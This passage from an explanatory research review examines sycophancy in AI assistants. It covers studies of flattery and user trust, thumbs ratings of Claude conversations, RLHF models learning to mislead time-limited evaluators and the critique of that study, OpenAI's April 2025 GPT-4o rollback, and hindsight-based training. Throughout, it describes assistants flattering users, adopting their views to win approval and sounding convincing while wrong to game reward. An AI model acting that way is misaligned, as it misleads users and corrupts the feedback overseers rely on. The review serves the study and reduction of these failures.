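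Perceived warmth mostly followed the same curve, but in conflicts over personal relationships it rose again for the most effusive replies. People in those conflicts may have seen extravagant praise as a friend taking their side. A reply can therefore seem both warm and untrustworthy, which is a reason to ask about warmth and trust separately.

Yu and Rau's participants may have been unusually alert to flattery. They read a series of replies, and after each one they answered questions about trust and questions such as whether the assistant was only telling them what they wanted to hear. A user who receives one supportive reply during a bad week isn't prompted to consider this.

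*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) also relied on people who had nothing to gain from the flattery. They read conversations between a chatbot and another user, and rated how far the chatbot had flattered the user, agreed uncritically and seemed enthusiastic. They also rated how much they trusted the chatbot and how good its information was. The table gives the correlations in two studies with just under 300 people each.

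| How the chatbot seemed | Trust | Quality of information |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering and eager to please | −0.26, −0.34 | −0.27, −0.33 |
| Uncritically agreeable | −0.01, 0.02 | −0.08, 0.00 |
| Enthusiastic | 0.24, 0.25 | 0.26, 0.26 |

Readers who perceived flattery trusted the chatbot less and thought less of its information, while uncritical agreement alone made no apparent difference. This is evidence against the idea that people simply reward sycophancy. However, the influence could run in either direction, because a reader who already distrusts a chatbot may be quicker to call its compliments excessive.

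The near-zero correlations for agreement are also misleading, because the chatbots that agreed most also tended to flatter most. Among conversations that seemed equally flattering, more agreement went with more trust, with partial correlations of 0.19 and 0.23, calculated from the correlations that Rehani and colleagues report. For agreement and quality of information, the partial correlations were 0.11 and 0.20. Readers apparently gave higher ratings for agreement and lower ratings for flattery, and the two effects roughly offset each other.

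Sun (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, found the same split in an experiment with 224 people. Half of the chatbots complimented the user, and half used a neutral tone. Within each group, some moved towards the user's opinion and others kept to their own. Moving towards the user's opinion lowered trust in the chatbots that paid compliments but raised it in the neutral ones.

Complaints about flattery are therefore a poor measure of sycophancy for developers. Raters may penalize gushing praise, like that of the GPT-4o update OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, but still reward an assistant that adopts their opinions in a sober tone. The sober assistant is also more likely to mislead them, because they trust it more.

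### Using an assistant without trusting it

*Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024) gives the strongest contrary result. Carro asked 100 people three factual questions, such as the month Napoleon died. Participants answered each question, could consult a chatbot, and gave a final answer. They had to use the chatbot for the first question only. Half had ordinary ChatGPT, and half had a version instructed always to agree with them.

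With ordinary ChatGPT, 47 of 50 people used the chatbot and followed it on all three questions. With the sycophantic version, 29 of 50 did. People's reported trust rose after they used ordinary ChatGPT and fell after they used the sycophantic version.

The fall in reported trust is less general than Carro concludes. Half of each group saw the correct answer after each question. Among users of the sycophantic version, trust fell significantly for those who saw these answers (p = 0.0016) but not for the rest (p = 0.26). Those who saw the answers may have lost trust because the chatbot was wrong, not because it agreed with them. Carro also excluded 70 of 170 participants, in some cases because the sycophantic version had not behaved sycophantically. She describes its agreement as highly exaggerated.

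The measure of reliance has another weakness. A chatbot that always agrees gives the user nothing to switch to, so the switch fraction is undefined. The difference between 47 and 29 therefore mainly reflects whether people chose to consult the chatbot, although that choice is also informative.

Even so, some people kept using a version they did not trust. Among those who never saw the correct answers, 16 used the sycophantic version throughout, and 15 of them said its responses were neither reliable nor accurate. Most of the 16 blamed its tendency to agree with them. They may have continued because asking was easy and they had no other source, since the rules forbade searching the web.

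Carro's result can be reconciled with higher ratings for agreement in personal conflicts. Someone who asks when an event happened wants information she lacks, so an answer that merely repeats her guess is plainly useless. But people describing a quarrel have already formed a view, and they can mistake an answer that repeats it for a second opinion. Sycophancy should therefore inflate ratings of factual answers less, provided raters are aware that they don't know the answer.

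### Trust, reliance or liking

The votes in HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment can show that people like agreement, but they can't show whether people trust a model, because nobody asked the voters what they expected of either one. People who chose a sycophantic assistant for its understanding and ease also showed mainly that they liked it, more than that they trusted it.

Some of the trust questions in Cheng and colleagues' experiments come close to measuring liking, such as whether the model is considerate. But participants also rated the approving chatbot as more capable and dependable, by almost as much, so liking is unlikely to be the whole explanation. People also trusted Naveed and Fain's default version more than their objective version, and they trusted Sun's neutral chatbots more when the chatbots adopted the user's opinion.

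There is much less evidence of reliance. The letters and the optional questions about facts come closest, but neither shows whether people would accept a claim from a sycophantic assistant if they did not already believe it. In the letters and the policy discussions, the lower-rated assistant may even have had more influence.

A further experiment could test this directly. After discussing a personal conflict with an assistant, each participant would answer a few unrelated factual questions, see the assistant's answers, some of them wrong, and answer again. If participants who had received the assistant's approval then adopted more of its answers than the others did, both right and wrong, its agreement would have produced trust that led them to rely on it. If they adopted no more than the others, their higher ratings would probably have reflected how the conversation felt.

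## Ratings from everyday use, and what training on them does

A tenant who gives a thumbs-up to advice about getting her deposit back does so unprompted, without a second answer to compare, and weeks before she can know whether her landlord will pay. A paid annotator rates every item in a batch, usually chooses between two answers, and has no deposit at stake. Developers use both kinds of rating to train models, but a thumbs-up is harder to interpret.

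### Who rates, and when

Suppose 1,000 people read an answer and 700 of them are satisfied. If 2% of the satisfied readers press thumbs up and 10% of the others press thumbs down, the developer receives 14 thumbs up and 30 thumbs down. Only 32% of the ratings are positive, although 70% of the readers were satisfied. If 5% of the satisfied readers pressed thumbs up instead of 2%, 54% of the ratings would be positive, even though the same number of readers were satisfied.

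Thumbs-up rates can therefore differ between two kinds of conversation because of who responds. People may press thumbs up more readily after a chatbot comforts them than after it fixes a spreadsheet. A developer can reduce this problem by asking a random sample of users for a rating, as long as most of them answer.

The timing of a rating also depends on the task. A programmer can run code before rating it, so a thumbs-down may record that the code failed. The tenant can rate only how good the advice seemed or how well she expects it to work. That expectation is close to trust as Lee and See define it.

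### Thumbs ratings of Claude conversations

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues studied more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic at the time. The team looked for three risks: that the conversation could leave the user with false beliefs, that the user was handing moral judgements to the AI, and that the user was handing it actions or decisions that depend on personal values. An example of the third is a user who has Claude write every message to a new partner and sends each one unchanged.

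A language model graded each risk as none, mild, moderate or severe, and checked for signs that the harm had already happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. The table compares the share of thumbs-up ratings in each group with the share among all rated conversations.

| What the conversation contained | Share of thumbs-up ratings |
|---|---|
| A moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds | Above average |
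| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
| Signs that the user had made a moral judgement at odds with their own values | Well below average |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | Well below average |

The groups in the last three rows all seem to have relied on Claude, but one gave high ratings and the other two gave low ones. A thumbs-up rate therefore can't be used to measure reliance.

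These groups probably differ in how much the users knew when they rated. Someone who wrongly believes that Claude has exposed a plot against her has no reason to complain, and Sharma and colleagues found in a separate sample that most users who had acted on such beliefs still held them. But a user who lost a friend over a message Claude drafted has learned how the advice turned out.

The low ratings result partly from the method, because the signs that the language model looked for included expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me". A person who writes that is unlikely to press thumbs up. The last row excludes users who followed Claude's script and were glad of it, as well as those who regretted it but never came back to say so. The result is good evidence that people rate a conversation lower once they regret it, but it doesn't show how often relying on Claude leads to regret.

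The groups with low ratings may also be small. In the separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, the same method found signs of actions against the user's values in 0.018% of conversations, and no signs of moral judgements at odds with the user's own. At that rate, 500,000 conversations would include about 90 with signs of such actions. Rated conversations may include more problem cases than ordinary ones, but the result for moral judgements could still be based on ratings from very few people.

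Sharma and colleagues point out two further limits. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, so a user may have been approving of a different part of it. The researchers also don't know how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. People who let an assistant decide for them may already like it and rate whatever it writes highly. The pattern held within every subject area, so the topic is unlikely to explain it, but differences between users still could. Cheng and colleagues found in experiments that people rated an approving chatbot above a disapproving one. This makes it more plausible that the replies themselves raise ratings, at least when the risk comes from agreement.

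The mix of people who give ratings can also change over time. The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk rose during the year, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. Sharma and colleagues could not identify the cause. Claude or its users may have changed. Newer models may also fail less often at ordinary tasks, so fewer people press thumbs down over a failure and personal conversations make up more of the remaining ratings.

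### A preference model that was nearly indifferent

Researchers can give a preference model several replies to the same message, which they can't do with past users. Sharma and colleagues had a language model write 3,600 conversations that invited an assistant to confirm a doubtful belief or take over a decision. They kept the 360 most likely to get such a reply and generated 32 replies to each.

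They then used best-of-N sampling, in which the researcher draws N replies and keeps the one the preference model scores highest. A larger N means stronger optimisation. Suppose 40% of the replies take over the user's decision. With N = 4, if the preference model always scored such replies below the others, one would be kept only when all four did so, or 2.6% of the time (0.4⁴). If it always scored them above the others, one would be kept whenever at least one of the four did so, or 87% of the time (1 − 0.6⁴).

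The standard preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, neither raised nor lowered the rate much as N grew. From the thumbs data alone, one might have expected it to raise the rate. Its training may have offset what users like in the moment. Or the high ratings may have reflected who was talking to Claude and about what, rather than the replies themselves. The test can't show which explanation is right, because the conversations were artificial and the model that labelled the replies sometimes gave different labels to replies with the same advice.

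Training an assistant against this preference model probably wouldn't make it take over more decisions. The training wouldn't discourage this behavior either, so a developer who wants the assistant to take over fewer decisions needs another training signal.

### How training can break the link between ratings and accuracy

For raters who can't check an answer, a convincing tone can at first be a sensible clue. Suppose an assistant's answers to legal questions divide as follows before training:

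| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing | 20% | 10% |
| Unconvincing | 40% | 30% |

Overall, 60% of the answers are right. The figure is 67% among convincing answers (20 out of 30) and 57% among unconvincing ones (40 out of 70), so a rater who prefers convincing answers does slightly better than chance. Training on her ratings can remove that advantage in four steps:

1. The reward model learns to give convincing answers higher scores, since that is the pattern in the ratings.
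2. The assistant gives more of the convincing answers that it could already write. If it gave only those, its accuracy would rise to 67%.
3. To earn more reward, the assistant has to make its other answers convincing as well. Changing the wording is usually easier than getting more answers right, which may take knowledge that the assistant lacks.
4. Once every answer sounds convincing, the reward no longer favours the ones that were right more often. Accuracy can fall back to 60%, and a convincing tone is no longer evidence that an answer is right.

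Meanwhile, the share of answers that raters like has risen from 30% to 100%. A developer who checks progress with more ratings of the same kind will see a large improvement where there is none.

A weak preference can be enough to start this process. RLHF penalizes moving away from the starting model, with weight β. The optimal model multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the probabilities to add to 1. Suppose 30% of the starting model's answers are convincing, and raters choose the convincing answer 56% of the time, which is a reward gap of 0.24 in the Bradley–Terry model. If β is 0.1, each convincing answer becomes about 11 times as likely relative to the others, and the share of convincing answers rises to 83%. If β is 0.05, it rises to 98%.

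These figures assume that the answers earn the same reward in every other respect and that the developer trains all the way to the best solution, so the shift may be smaller in practice. The calculation is still relevant to the dispute over sycophancy in preference datasets, where the more agreeable answer won only slightly more often, because training can turn a small margin in the votes into a strong tendency in the assistant. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out formal conditions that link preference data to such changes.

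### Evaluators' mistakes before and after RLHF

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training had this effect on human evaluators. It distinguishes three quantities: whether an output is correct, whether a person with limited time judges it correct, and the training reward that stands in for that person's judgement. RLHF raises the reward directly and may or may not raise the other two.

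The study compared small language models before and after RLHF on two tasks with known answers. In the first, the model read a long text, chose one of two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Evaluators could read the text and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, the model wrote a program, and computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run the program and write their own tests. For each task, the evaluators judged outputs on 250 questions without knowing whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

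| Task and training reward | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, with a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, with a reward for passing the two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

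Evaluators' approval of outputs rose by between 6.0 and 14.3 percentage points after training, but the outputs were hardly more accurate. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical study that uses the experiment as an example, reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points with the reward model based on Chatbot Arena. Evaluators' error rate was 58.5%, higher than the 50% expected from random guessing.

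Evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the models were trained, and spent slightly longer on the programs afterwards, so less effort doesn't explain the change. Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness itself as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled evaluators far less often. This suggests the flaws in the other rewards caused the problem.

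### Missing text in the question-answering experiment

The flaws were larger than Wen and colleagues had reported. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training software cut each text to 482 tokens, from an average of about 5,000. Using GPT-4o as a judge, they estimate that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were given none of the text, so they had no basis for distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. The assistant therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

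Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the second reward in the table. They gave the full text to both the assistant and the reward model, switched to a newer language model that could process it, and had the assistant reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%. Even an evaluator who approved every answer from that assistant would be wrong only 28% of the time.

The re-run covers only one of the three rewards, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation. Missing text also may not explain all of the original result. When they cut the text again but kept the newer model, the assistant's accuracy stayed close to chance and no longer fell as its reward rose. They found a milder version of the problem in the programming experiment, where the software cut off roughly a third of the task descriptions, but they doubt this accounts for most of the effect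 there.

Wen and colleagues defend their design in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They argue that training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that they withheld the text from the reward model on purpose because real evaluators don't have time to check a long document. The second argument is partly convincing, since a text of 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes to read and the evaluators had three. But it doesn't justify withholding most of the text from the assistant, which is supposed to have more information than the people who rate it.

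The error rates are therefore poor estimates of RLHF's general effect, because they come from an assistant that mostly lacked the facts and a reward that mostly couldn't detect errors. When both had the facts, training on preferences made the assistant more accurate, which fits the evidence that ratings follow accuracy more closely when raters can check it.

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can reward models for misleading people, and say this has happened in real products. They attribute those cases to user feedback and warn against assuming that paid annotators' ratings have the same effect.

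### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, after giving users' ratings a larger role in the model's training. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April, the company had decided that this behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

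OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. It believes the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

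This is OpenAI's early assessment, and the company also names other possible contributors, including fresher data and ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. It does not report retraining the model without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

The account is clearer about why testing failed. Before the release, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users, and their thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage compared well with those for the existing model. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific release test for sycophancy, and it released the model based on the users' response.

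The user trial could not have been an independent check on the thumbs signal. If training teaches a model to earn thumbs up by agreeing with people, a trial that counts thumbs up will show an improvement. A test using questions with known answers, or users who are plainly mistaken, would have been more informative.

OpenAI announced several changes in the week after it began the rollback. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In the longer account of 2 May, it said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release checks. It also promised to block a release over problems with deception or personality even when user trials look good, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to let volunteers try some models early.

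These are statements of intent, and neither post explains how OpenAI would measure long-term satisfaction. Satisfaction ratings collected after a month would probably be lower for advice that had visibly failed by then. They would be less likely to reveal a false belief that the user still holds, since Claude users with such beliefs gave high ratings.

### Ratings given after the outcome

A more direct remedy is to ask for the rating after the person has seen the result. Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and only 30% of those on sale have it. Buying a suitable one is worth 1 point to her, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. One assistant assures her that a television picked at random will be suitable, and she comes to think this is 90% likely. She buys one because she expects to gain 0.8 points (0.9 − 0.1), but on average she will lose 0.4 (0.3 − 0.7). If a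 second assistant instead tells her the true odds, she buys nothing.

If she rates each assistant by what she expects to gain, the first gets 0.8 and the second gets 0. Once she has unpacked the television, her rating of the first falls to −0.4 on average, while the second still gets 0. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) call the earlier judgement foresight and the later one hindsight. Foresight depends on what the person believes after the conversation, and the assistant can change those beliefs. A foresight rating is therefore close to a measure of trust, and training on it rewards an assistant for raising trust whether or not the assistant deserves it.

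Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and letting people act on bad advice is unethical. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the outcome:

1. A simulated customer asks the assistant about three products and decides which one to buy, if any. The assistant can see every product's features, but the customer can't.
2. A language model simulates what happens next, such as whether the product meets the customer's requirement.
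3. An evaluator sees this outcome and then says which of two such interactions was better.
4. The developer trains the assistant on these choices in the usual way.

They trained one assistant like this and another on choices that the evaluator made before seeing any outcome. Then 200 people shopped with one assistant or the other in ten scenarios. Participants rated the assistant after deciding. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and all participants rated the assistant again. Each decision also received a score, from −1 for an unsuitable purchase to 1 for the cheapest suitable one.

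| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on hindsight judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score for the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings differ by 0.05, well within the margin of error of about 0.28. A developer who collected only those ratings would either conclude that the assistants were equally good or choose the one that left people worse off than if they had bought nothing. The immediate rating had no detectable correlation with the quality of the decision among people who used that assistant, but it did among those who used the other one. So whether immediate ratings correlate with quality can depend on how the developer trained the assistant.

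The training covered only shopping, but it also affected performance on other tasks. On a set of tests for invented facts, the original model averaged 0.44, the one trained on immediate judgements 0.43 and the one trained on hindsight judgements 0.50.

The evaluator that produced the training data was a language model, so the experiment does not show that people's own immediate ratings would have made the assistant misleading. The human participants were shopping for a requirement the researchers had given them. Their second ratings may also have moved partly because the researchers asked them the same question twice, with new information in between, which makes the study's purpose easy to guess. Repeating the question can't explain the difference in the quality of their decisions.

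Shopping also suits this method unusually well, because a table lists what each product can do. To simulate whether the tenant gets her deposit back, a model has to apply the law correctly and predict what her landlord will do. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator can contain errors without giving the assistant an incentive to mislead, as long as the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant told the user. But if the simulator makes the same legal errors as the assistant, wrong advice will appear to work and the evaluator will reward it.

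Developers can collect real outcomes on a small scale by asking a random sample of users, a month after a conversation about a decision, what they did and how it turned out. The answers would also show whether users relied on the advice, which a thumbs-up does not. Many users won't reply, and some outcomes depend on luck. A tenant may follow sound advice and still lose her case, so a developer would need many reports to tell good advice from bad.

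Some mistakes would never appear in the replies. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, participants who bought nothing learned nothing new before rating again, so their second ratings did not penalize an assistant that had wrongly talked them out of a suitable product. Similarly, if a chatbot wrongly tells the tenant that she has no claim to her deposit, she may never ask for it and may still think the advice was good a month later.
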